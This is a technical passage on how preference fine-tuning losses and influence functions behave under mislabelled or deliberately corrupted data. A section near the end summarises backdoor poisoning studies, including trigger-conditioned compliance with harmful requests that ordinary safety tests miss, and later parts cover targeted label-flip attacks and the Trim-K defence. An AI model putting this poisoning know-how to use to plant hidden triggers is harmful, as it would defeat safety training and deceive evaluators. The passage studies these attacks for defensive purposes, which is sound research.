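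The improvement shows that the removed pairs were harmful or at least unnecessary for training, but not that their labels were wrong. This distinction is clearer in *Clean First, Align Later*, where Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored each resulting model's responses with a separate reward model. The table gives average scores for HH, where the model trained on the uncleaned data scored 6.00.

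| Pairs selected for cleaning | Score after removing them | Score after reversing their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest margins under eight reward models trained on HH | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| Most of six public reward models disagree with the label | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| All six disagree with the label | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| Prompts with the fewest topic tags | 6.72 | not run |

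The method in the first row is the closest to that of Fujisawa and colleagues, because it also trains on the noisy data and treats the labels that fit worst as suspect. Removing the pairs with those labels helped a little, but reversing them clearly did harm. The filter in the last row does not use the labels at all, yet it raised the score by more than twice as much as removing those pairs did. A gain after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filter found labelling errors.

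Across Yeh and Li's four datasets, removing the selected pairs gave a higher score than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. This suggests that the selected pairs were a mixture of flipped labels, near-ties and pairs of bad answers, for which removal is safer. If most had been good pairs with flipped labels, reversing the labels should have done at least as well, since it corrects the error and keeps the data.

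## How accurate are influence functions in a real language model?

We can prove that a loss redescends without taking measurements or calculating the Hessian, because the Hessian depends only on the clean data and stays fixed as a label becomes less plausible. Scoring examples to find out which of 20,000 preference pairs moved a particular model is much harder. It requires the Hessian at whatever parameters training stopped at, and retraining can show that the scores are wrong.

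### What stands in for the Hessian

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and inverting it would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations. The matrix usually isn't positive definite either. In a network the margin g is a curved function of the parameters, so a pair's contribution to the DPO Hessian is

σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) ∇g ∇gᵀ − (1 − σ(g)) ∇²g.

The ∇g∇gᵀ term never makes the curvature negative. The ∇²g term, which vanishes in a log-linear model, can have either sign, and its factor 1 − σ(g) is largest for the pairs the model fits worst. The predicted move has the wrong sign in directions where the total curvature is negative, and it is very large where the total curvature is close to zero.

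The usual fix is to drop the ∇²g term, which leaves the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and to add a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Damping shrinks scores most where the curvature is low, so damped scores most understate the effect of wrong labels on subjects that few pairs cover. In the earlier example, a reversed pair on a rare medical topic had an influence of −1,000 on the medical parameter because the curvature there was only 0.0009. Damping of 0.01 cuts this to −83, while the influence of an ordinary reversed pair only drops from −10 to −9.

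The Gauss-Newton repair also assumes that the loss is convex in the network's output, so its guarantee covers DPO but not redescending losses, which are not convex. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, every pair with a negative margin contributes negative curvature even without the ∇²g term. At g = −1, the factor in front of ∇g∇gᵀ is −0.21, compared with +0.20 under DPO.

Even the repaired matrix is too large to invert directly. Gradient similarity, the approximation that takes the least compute, replaces it with the identity matrix, so a training example's score is the dot product of its gradient with the test gradient. This treats the loss as equally curved in all directions. The medical pair and the ordinary pair would get the same score for equally large test gradients, although their influences differ a hundredfold.

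Conjugate gradient instead solves the equation (H + λI)x = ∇f step by step, where f is the test quantity. Each step needs only the product of H with one vector, which takes about as much compute as a gradient, so there is no need to store the full matrix. LiSSA, a related method, uses small random batches but often takes thousands of steps per test example.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) treats a network's layers as independent. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the layer's inputs a and an error signal s passed back from the output. The layer's curvature is therefore the average of the product of aaᵀ and ssᵀ, which K-FAC approximates by averaging each separately and multiplying the results. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million each. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023)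 used a refined version called EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to score training text for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

### What the scores measure

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the effects of retraining, starting with networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a large image classifier trained on 1.2 million pictures, correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was an unreliable comparison for that model, because two more passes through the full, unchanged dataset changed the loss on one test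 image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single picture.

Removing many examples at once creates a further problem, because the formula adds up their separate effects and still includes the removed examples' resistance to changes in θ. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 labels favour response A. If we remove 50 of the 100 labels for B, the formula predicts that θ rises by 0.50, but it actually rises by 0.69. If we remove all 100, the formula predicts a rise of 1.0, but θ no longer has a finite optimum.

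Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, mostly found the same underestimation in logistic regressions on five real datasets after removing groups of 0.25 to 25 percent of the examples. The predicted and actual effects still ranked the groups very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers also constructed cases where this pattern fails, so it isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

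Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence scores in neural networks are good estimates of how a model would change if it stayed near its existing parameters, but not of how it would change if retrained from scratch. Damping keeps the estimated change closer to those parameters. Retraining for longer also moves the model towards an optimum that the original run never reached. In the networks they tested, these differences accounted for most of the gap between the scores and the results of retraining. Errors from the linear extrapolation and from solving the equation approximately were much smaller.

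They named the quantity that the scores do estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

average of Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + ε ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θₛ denotes the parameters at which training stopped and ℓ is the loss on the added example. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the output on training example i has moved from its value at θₛ. For DPO, it equals the KL divergence between the old and the new probabilities of the pair's two possible labels. The recorded labels drop out, and the model's own predictions take their place. This makes θₛ the optimum when ε is zero, even if training stopped early.

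In the one-parameter example, the influence of −3.7 computed when training stopped at θ = 1 was wrong for the stopping point, but it is exact for the PBRF without damping. A model with θ = 1 gives response A a probability of 73 percent, and reversed pairs would have an influence of −3.7 if 73 percent of the clean labels favoured A rather than 90 percent.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, from a dataset of handwritten digits. The table shows how well influence scores correlated with three measures of the change in test loss.

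| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, the retraining columns are noisy, but their difference from the last column is too large to be chance. Bae and colleagues consider the PBRF sufficient for many practical purposes, including finding mislabelled examples. It seems less suitable for estimating how a model would have turned out with correct labels, because it keeps the predictions close to those of the model trained on the wrong labels.

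Grosse and colleagues also checked their scores against the PBRF, because retraining would have taken too much compute. They left open how well the PBRF describes training. On a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC and LiSSA agreed with the PBRF about equally well, and gradient similarity did worse. Grosse and colleagues scored only pretraining text and used only the weights in some of each model's layers, so their results don't extend directly to preference fine-tuning.

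### Checking the scores by retraining

Researchers can reduce the noise of single removals by retraining on many random subsets. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) does this for GPT-2. It retrains the model on 100 random halves of the training data, sums the influence scores over each half, and checks whether the sums rank the retrained models correctly by test loss. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trains 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed. It notes that influence scores may miss redundant sentences, which matter only when all of them are removed together.

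Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether sentences with high influence scores contain the pattern or fact the model learned. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative sentence. The largest model got 86 percent of the test items for this pattern right when trained with the relevant sentences and 54 percent when trained without them (guessing would get 50 percent). When only the full model got an item right, it had probably learned the answer from the removed sentences, so those sentences should have high influence scores.

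The researchers scored about 5 million sentences and counted how many of the top ten for each item showed the pattern or fact. For sentences like "There are few cars", the best influence method reached 86 percent. It reached at most 51 percent for words like "anymore" and for word order in questions, 30 percent for pronouns such as "himself", and 35 percent for facts. K-FAC did best on grammar, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. BM25, a keyword search, had a perfect score on the "himself" sentences and matched the best influence method on word order, though it did worse on the rest.

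A miss in this test isn't always an error, because a related sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The misses for facts are harder to explain this way. With K-FAC and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names that the fact connects, and 19 percent mentioned both. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the method also needed a wrong version of the test sentence to compare with the right one. A preference margin already includes this kind of comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between runs.

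Some uses need much less accuracy. Quinzan and colleagues use only the length of the predicted parameter shift to detect whether a batch of coding prompts includes any that lead a model to write insecure code. To save computation, they keep only one of K-FAC's two matrices for each layer. The model completes each prompt, and a statistical test compares the average shift length for the batch with the average for harmless prompts, so an error that affects both equally cancels out.

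The experiments covered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with detection measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For code that handles logins and permissions, the area was roughly 0.6 to 0.85 at the lowest share of bad prompts and close to 1 once 40 to 50 percent were bad. For cloud and network code, the area peaked between 0.88 and 0.98. These results concern prompts that arrive after training, so they don't establish that the scores predict the effect of training data. The competing methods were three programs that scan code for known weaknesses. A comparison with the length of the raw gradient would show whether the curvature correction improves detection.

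### Pruning preference data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried to improve a reward model by removing harmful training pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for three epochs (passes through the data) on about 8,500 pairs of summaries, training only about 1.2 million LoRA weights. They used conjugate gradient to estimate each pair's effect on the loss over 100 validation pairs. Retraining without the 10 percent estimated to be most harmful raised test accuracy by 1.5 points. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain is not statistically significant.

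Gradient similarity was about as good as random choice at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30 percent of pairs it rated most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30 percent by influence left accuracy at about 56 percent. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful pairs than for helpful ones.

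Their solver may also be at fault, because conjugate gradient assumes a fixed matrix and their algorithm re-estimates the matrix from a new batch of 20 pairs at each step. They also left out the posts being summarized, so the model could not check whether a summary was accurate.

Even an accurate score may not identify the best training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and scored each pair against 3,000 validation pairs. They split the pairs into thirds by score and continued training on each third separately. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on 300 test pairs and made the average test margin negative. With the highest third, the average margin kept growing, but the loss fell and then rose, which suggests that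 a few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others shrank. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily. Their truncated influence function therefore keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper cut-off.

They attribute the poor result for the highest third to overfitting to an imperfect validation set. Another cause could be that their scores use the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, so a pair can score highly because it has a large gradient in a direction that many other pairs already determine.

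Scoring 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on Llama-3.2-1B. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with two quantities that can be computed without gradients. One is the pair's margin, and the other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation set. They kept the pairs in the middle range on both, which was 64 percent of the data for the two models below. The table shows the DPO-trained model's win rate, in percent, against the same model before preference training.

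| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.6 | 61.4 |
| 64% chosen by an external reward model | 82.7 | 64.2 |
| 64% chosen by the two quantities | 84.0 | 67.3 |

Keeping pairs with middling margins resembles Hölder-DPO, whose gradient weight is also small at both extremes of the margin. The experiment added no flipped labels, so the gain may not come from removing wrong ones.

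Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. They found that the selected pairs differed between models, with more overlap within a family of models than across families, and that selection based on the model being trained usually beat selection by GPT-4 or an outside reward model. Overlap is indirect evidence for their conclusion, and training each model on the pairs chosen for another would test it more directly. But the formula gives a reason to expect their conclusion, because the gradient weight, the leverage and the Hessian all depend on the model as well as on the pair.

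### The optimum and a model after three epochs

Fujisawa and colleagues' theorem describes the exact optimum, but they trained their models for three epochs. In the one-parameter example, a reversed pair with a feature difference of 3 has an influence of −33.3 under DPO and −0.51 under Hölder-DPO with γ = 1, a 65-fold difference. Both figures assume training has reached the optimum.

Suppose instead that training starts at θ = 0, descends smoothly and stops when the clean model reaches θ = 1. Let F(θ) be the pull of the clean pairs on θ and c(θ) the pull of the reversed pairs. The shift per unit of contamination, δ, starts at zero and changes at the rate

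F′(θ)δ + c(θ) − F(θ).

At the stopping point, δ is −7.2 under DPO and −3.3 under Hölder-DPO. The advantage of the redescending loss has fallen from 65-fold to about twofold. Under Hölder-DPO, the reversed pair does more than six times as much damage as it would at the optimum. It had a strong effect on the model early in training, while its label still looked plausible, and training stopped before the clean pairs could undo most of that effect.

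Even when the model is not at an optimum, the gradient weight determines how strongly a pair affects the next training step. Under a redescending loss, a pair that the model strongly contradicts has almost no effect on that step. The harm the pair did earlier depends on the learning rate, the order of the data and the length of training, none of which appear in the influence function. The only sure way to measure that harm is to retrain the model without the wrong labels.

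## What does the analysis miss when corruption is heavy or deliberate?

The influence function is a slope at zero contamination, so it describes the effect of the first few wrong labels. Statisticians call resistance to these errors local robustness. Global robustness is resistance to larger amounts of corruption, such as 20 or 40 percent of the data, including when someone has chosen the corrupted examples to do harm. A loss can have either kind of robustness without the other.

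### Worst-case bias and the breakdown point

The worst-case bias at a contamination share ε is the largest shift that corrupting that share of the data can cause. The breakdown point, the share at which this shift becomes unlimited, is zero for the mean and 50 percent for the median.

Between those extremes, the slope becomes a less accurate predictor of the worst-case shift as contamination increases. For measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the median's influence never exceeds 1.25. At 10 percent contamination, the slope therefore predicts a shift of at most 0.125, and the true worst case is 0.14. At 40 percent, the predicted maximum is 0.50, but the true worst case is 0.97. At 50 percent, the predicted maximum is 0.63, but the true shift can be arbitrarily large.

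A high breakdown point doesn't by itself make a method useful. *Breakdown and groups* points out that in logistic regression, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1. Similarly, in preference fine-tuning, wrong labels can't harm a reference model that is left untrained. Any claim of robustness therefore also needs a measure of how much the method learns from correct labels.

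### Estimators with the same slope and different behaviour

Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, proposed choosing the model that minimises the Hellinger distance to the data. For outcomes that we can count, this is the sum over all outcomes of

(√data share − √model probability)².

Beran showed that minimum Hellinger distance estimation is as accurate as maximum likelihood in large samples when the model is correct, and is also robust when the data depart slightly from the model. Because of the first property, the two methods have the same influence function. For the mean of a normal distribution, that function is unbounded, so the Hellinger estimate is as fragile as the ordinary average when judged by its influence function.

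The test gives the wrong answer, for example, when clean data are counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and a share ε of them is replaced by the count 20. The influence of a 20 on the estimated mean is 19 under both maximum likelihood and the Hellinger method. At ε = 0.01, the maximum likelihood estimate moves from 1 to 1.19, as its influence predicts, but the Hellinger estimate moves by only about 0.0000000015.

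The clean model gives a count of 20 a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the derivative at ε = 0 predicts the shift in the Hellinger estimate only while ε is much smaller than that. For larger ε, the shift starts out tiny and grows with the square root of ε. The derivative is correct, but it applies only to amounts of contamination too small to occur in any real dataset.

Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, explained the discrepancy with a residual adjustment function, A(δ), where δ is the relative excess of the data over the model at a given outcome, (data − model)/model. Maximum likelihood uses A(δ) = δ, and the Hellinger distance uses A(δ) = 2(√(1 + δ) − 1). The influence function depends only on the slope at δ = 0, which is 1 for both. In the Poisson example, δ is about 7 × 10¹⁶, and the Hellinger function reduces it by a factor of about 100 million. Lindsay also proved a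 breakdown point of 50 percent for estimators of this kind.

The effect is smaller in realistic samples, though still clear. Basu and Lindsay (1994), in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, drew 50 samples of 50 measurements from a normal distribution with mean 0. After contamination, the sample mean averaged 0.31, and the Hellinger estimate averaged between 0.11 and 0.26, depending on how much they smoothed the data first. On clean data, the version that averaged 0.11 had a standard deviation of 0.148, barely above the sample mean's 0.144. Huber's estimator, which has bounded influence, did slightly worse at its strictest setting, with a bias of 0.13 after contamination and a standard deviation of 0.172 on clean data.

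One remedy is to measure the shift at a realistic share of corrupted examples and divide by that share, instead of taking the limit as the share goes to zero. According to *Dual φ-divergences estimation in normal models* (2011), both Hampel and Beran recommended this, and *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimators for Complex Survey Designs* (2025) does it at 10 percent contamination.

None of the preference losses discussed so far uses the Hellinger distance, but a preference loss can also fail the redescending test without being fragile. For example, rDPO and the unhinged loss fail it and still tolerate random label flips at high rates. Fujisawa and colleagues classify losses by their slope at zero contamination, which doesn't determine how a loss behaves when 40 percent of labels are wrong.

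### Collapse towards the reference model

DPO in a log-linear model is a logistic regression on feature differences. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that adding outliers to a logistic regression can drive the slopes to zero but never sends the estimate to infinity. Two badly placed points per feature are enough to drive the slopes to zero, however large the dataset.

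The proof that the estimate stays finite also works for preference pairs. At the reference model every margin is zero, so every pair, corrupted or clean, has a loss of 0.69. If no setting of the parameters ranks every clean pair correctly, then moving the parameters far enough in any direction makes the loss on some clean pair exceed the total loss at the reference model. The optimum therefore lies within a fixed distance of the reference model, whatever the added pairs contain.

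For DPO, zero in the regression corresponds to the reference model, so a collapse to zero undoes the preference training. The one-parameter example shows this. As before, 90 percent of clean labels favour response A, and the clean optimum is θ* = 2.20. Pairs with reversed labels make up 1 percent of the data, and the table gives results for different values of their feature difference.

| Feature difference of the reversed pairs | Optimum predicted by the influence function | Actual DPO optimum |
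|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| 30 | −1.14 | 0.39 |
| 100 | −8.9 | −0.004 |
| 1,000 | −109 | −0.003 |

In the lower rows, the influence function predicts that the model will give the wrong answer a probability near 1. The actual model gives the two answers nearly equal probability, because the reversed pairs stop lowering θ once it is slightly below zero and the model fits them.

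Feature differences of 100 are unlikely if something bounds the policy gradient. With a difference of 1, θ reaches zero only when 44 percent of the pairs are reversed. The table still suggests that a few mislabelled pairs with very high leverage would tend to return a DPO model to its earlier behaviour, more than to make it extreme. How bad that is depends on what the preference stage was for. If it taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, a return to the reference model removes the refusals.

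A model close to the reference can also rank responses badly. At θ = −0.004, the example model prefers the worse response in every pair, though by a small margin. Croux and colleagues added one point to a medical dataset of 39 observations and varied its position. At the worst positions, the share of correctly classified cases fell close to 50 percent. They also warn that this failure is hard to notice, because the standard errors of a logistic estimate grow when it goes to infinity but not when it shrinks to zero.

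The theorem from Croux and colleagues covers added data, whereas a flipped label replaces a correct one. Replacement can remove the disagreement between labels that keeps the estimate finite. In the example, if someone flips the 10 percent of labels that favour B, every label favours A and the DPO optimum is infinite. Croux and colleagues cite an earlier result that the number of replacements needed to make the estimate infinite depends only on the data and is the same for every sensible estimator. In language models, this disagreement is often missing from the start, and only early stopping keeps the margins finite.

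A redescending loss can prevent the collapse. Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, fitted a logistic curve by minimising the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which is the Hölder-DPO loss with γ = 1 up to a constant. Adding 5 and then 10 outliers flattened the maximum-likelihood curve but left theirs almost unchanged. They also note a drawback, which is that the loss is no longer convex.

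### Where training starts

A non-convex loss can have several optima, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Preference fine-tuning starts from the reference model, where Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 gives every pair the same weight, 0.375. The first steps therefore follow the summed gradient of all pairs. Labels that agree with this direction become more likely under the model, and labels that disagree become outliers.

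If the reversed pairs in the earlier example with 90 percent agreement have a feature difference of 3 and make up 25 percent of the data, the clean pairs push θ up with a force of 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.375 = 0.225. The reversed pairs push it down with a force of 0.25 × 3 × 0.375 = 0.281. Training therefore moves θ in the wrong direction even though three quarters of the pairs are clean, because the reversed pairs' larger feature difference gives each of them more leverage.

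Training settles at θ = −0.24, where the model fits the reversed pairs well enough that they have lost part of their weight. If training had started above θ = 0.24, the model would have found the reversed pairs so implausible that the clean pairs outweighed them, and θ would have kept rising. The table gives the outcome for other shares of reversed pairs.

| Share of reversed pairs | DPO optimum | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2), starting at θ = 0 | Starting points from which Hölder-DPO succeeds |
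|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | keeps rising | all |
| 20% | 0.03 | keeps rising | all |
| 25% | −0.10 | stops at −0.24 | above 0.24 |
| 30% | −0.21 | stops at −0.35 | above 0.35 |
| 40% | −0.37 | stops at −0.50 | above 0.50 |

At 20 percent corruption, Hölder-DPO does far better than DPO, whose optimum is almost the same as the reference model. Just above 21 percent, the optimum under both losses begins to favour the wrong response, and Hölder-DPO's favours it more strongly. The threshold is the same because each loss weights all pairs equally at a margin of zero. This threshold can't be found from the influence function, which describes only behaviour near the clean solution.

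Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, worked out when non-convex robust losses still succeed in linear regression. The slope of the loss must be bounded, and the average loss must curve upwards in a region around the true parameters. Any point in that region where the gradient is zero is then close to the true parameters, and the error shrinks with more data as fast as it does for standard methods with well-behaved noise. Gradient descent that starts inside the region also stays there. The theorem gives no guarantee outside the region, where gradient descent may end at a bad local optimum.

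To get inside the region, Loh first fits a convex loss, such as Huber's, and uses the result as the starting point for the redescending loss. For preference data, this would mean running DPO before switching to Hölder-DPO, and RW-DPO also begins with ordinary DPO. Starting from DPO would not help in the example, because at 25 percent corruption the DPO optimum of −0.10 lies on the wrong side of the barrier at 0.24.

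Loh's convex first stage works because its estimate is already close to the truth when the extreme errors are in the outcomes. Losses that depend only on the size of the error are not robust to extreme feature values, so high-leverage pairs can ruin the first stage too. Starting with a small set of pairs whose labels have been carefully checked would be safer. If training on that set brought θ to 0.5, Hölder-DPO could then recover with 30 percent of pairs reversed, but 40 percent would leave it at the barrier.

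### Wrong labels that agree with one another

Careless errors tend to contradict each other as well as the correct labels. Someone who corrupts data on purpose can make the wrong examples follow a consistent pattern, which a model can learn. Once the model has learned it, the corrupted examples are no longer outliers. A redescending loss then does not reduce their weight, and may reduce the weight of the correct examples that contradict them.

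The worst case is a feature that all the corrupted pairs share, that no clean pair has, and that is governed by a separate parameter. The loss on clean data has zero curvature in that parameter, so the Hessian has no inverse and the influence function doesn't exist. The corrupted pairs alone determine the parameter's value, however many clean pairs there are. A model trained with any fixed loss considered here would learn the pattern, because the corrupted pairs start with the same weight as any others and no clean pair pushes the parameter the other way. Sorting pairs by σ(g) after training would then rank the corrupted labels among the most trustworthy in the dataset.

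This type of corruption is called a backdoor when the learned behaviour appears only if a particular phrase, the trigger, is present. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many corrupted documents are needed to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

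The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the share of corrupted text fell from 0.0035 percent to 0.00016 percent, but the corruption was just as effective. As datasets grow, the share needed for a backdoor goes to zero. The contamination share ε, which both the influence function and the breakdown point depend on, is therefore a poor measure of this threat.

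The zero-curvature argument offers a likely reason. In a single pass through the data, each corrupted document contributes to one update, and clean documents without the trigger do little to reverse it. The total push therefore depends on the number of corrupted documents and hardly at all on the number of clean ones. Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on corrupted data. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switches the output language, however, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

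The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixtures of ordinary instructions, refusals of harmful requests, and corrupted examples in which a harmful request contained a trigger and the response complied. The attack's success depended on the number of corrupted examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the problem.

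None of these experiments used preference pairs or a redescending loss. A redescending loss might well stop the gibberish backdoor. Random tokens are unpredictable even to a model trained on them, so each one would keep a very low probability and a very low weight. The loss would probably give no lasting protection against examples of compliance with harmful requests, because these are fluent text that a model can learn to predict.

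### Trim-K Robust DPO

If a label's plausibility can't be trusted, a defence can ignore the labels and limit how much any one pair can influence the model. Croux and colleagues did this for logistic regression by discarding every point with unusual features before fitting. In simulations with about 10 percent badly placed outliers, their estimates stayed almost unbiased. Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to preference data in Trim-K Robust DPO.

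Their rule uses the leverage score described earlier, the length of βv, where v is the pair's feature difference. The defender picks a number K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. Flipping a pair's label doesn't change its score, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't affect which pairs the defender removes. A softer version keeps the high-scoring pairs but gives them less weight.

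The guarantee holds for any set of at most K flips, including one chosen by somebody who knows the defence. Let N be the number of pairs and s the (K + 1)th highest score, which is the highest among the pairs that remain. At every θ, the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data then differs from the gradient of DPO on the full, clean data by at most

B + Ks/(N − K),

where B is the error from discarding clean pairs. Dividing this by the lowest curvature gives a limit on how far the parameters can move, however long training lasts. The proof requires a log-linear model, training that stays within a fixed distance of the reference model, and a K no smaller than the true number of flips.

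This limit doesn't show that trimming is better than not trimming. Without trimming, K flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. Yang and colleagues' explicit bound on B is that same quantity plus Ks/N, so their total limit is always larger than the corresponding limit for plain DPO. They say that the theorem does not rank methods, and evidence that trimming helps has to come from experiments.

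Yang and colleagues trained log-linear models on 160,000 pairs from SHP, using features from a small frozen text encoder, and flipped 30 percent of the labels in three ways. Random flips did not depend on the features. High-leverage flips changed the labels of the pairs with the highest scores. Targeted flips were selected to push the model towards a chosen wrong policy. The table gives the KL divergence from the model that DPO learns on clean data, so lower is better. The penalty is the quadratic one that keeps the parameters near the reference model.

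| Method | No flips | Random | High-leverage | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

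Trim-K does best against high-leverage flips, where attack and defence use the same score. It removes exactly the flipped pairs, and the remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30 percent of the data. It removes only 42 percent of targeted flips, along with many clean pairs, and ends up worse than plain DPO. Against targeted flips, the penalty alone accounts for over 90 percent of the improvement from 0.289 to 0.118. But when the rate of targeted flips was only 5 percent, the penalty did more harm than the attack on all three datasets that Yang and colleagues tried.

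rDPO and Dr. DPO show how badly protection against one kind of error can transfer to another. rDPO, given the true flip rate, is the best method under random flips and the worst under targeted ones, because its correction assumes that the flips are independent of the pairs. Dr. DPO is a redescending loss, and targeted flips moved it more than three times as far from the clean model as they moved DPO. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that it favours pairs the model already fits, and under a coordinated attack these can be the flipped ones.

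Dr. DPO's other results are harder to explain. At the β′ = 1 setting used, its optimum should differ from DPO's on clean data and should not move under random flips. The table shows neither, so I would not rely much on the exact figures.

Wasserstein DPO, a method designed for changes in the population of judges, has the lowest divergence under targeted flips. It penalises distance from the reference model, and its score barely changes across the four columns, which suggests that it learned little from any of the datasets. A calculation from Yang and colleagues' numbers also suggests that learning little helps under this attack. The reference model, which has had no preference training, lies halfway between the clean model and the attacker's target. Those two are 40.3 units apart in parameter space, so the reference model is about 20.2 units from the clean one. Under the targeted attack,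 DPO finished 30.7 units from the clean model and Trim-K with the penalty finished 21.2 units from it, so by this measure both did worse than no preference training.

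## What correct data does a redescending loss ignore?

A coordinated attack can defeat a redescending loss by making wrong labels look plausible. The loss can also ignore correct labels that look implausible, because the gradient weight depends only on the probability the model gives to a label. A sincere minority opinion or an exception to a general rule therefore loses weight just as a careless labeling error does.

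Suppose a model has learned from ordinary pairs that longer answers win, but on one kind of question the shorter answer is better. The general rule has pushed the margin of pairs with that kind of question to −5, and a separate parameter could represent the exception. If only that parameter changes, bringing the margin back to zero takes about 14 times as many small training steps under Hölder-DPO with γ = 1 as under DPO, and over 300 times as many with the default γ = 2.

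### What γ does to preference strengths

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B. The earlier formula for the optimal margin in A's favour, log[p/(1 − p)]/(2 − γ), gives the point where the labels for A and the labels for B push equally hard:

p σ^γ (1 − σ)² = (1 − p)(1 − σ)^γ σ²,

which simplifies to

p/(1 − p) = [σ/(1 − σ)]^(2−γ).

The odds of A among people equal the model's odds of A raised to the power 2 − γ. The table gives the probability of A that the model converges to.

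| γ | 60% of people prefer A | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 55% | 75% | 91% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 98.8% | 99.99% |
| 1.9 | 98.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only γ = 1, where the loss is a squared error, recovers the true shares.

At γ = 2, training moves the model toward certainty in every majority response, and stopping early preserves only a little of the difference between narrow and wide majorities. If each pair has its own margin, then by the time a pair with 99 percent agreement reaches a margin of 3, a pair with 60 percent agreement has reached 1.9. The model then gives the second pair's majority response a probability of 87 percent, although people split 60 to 40.

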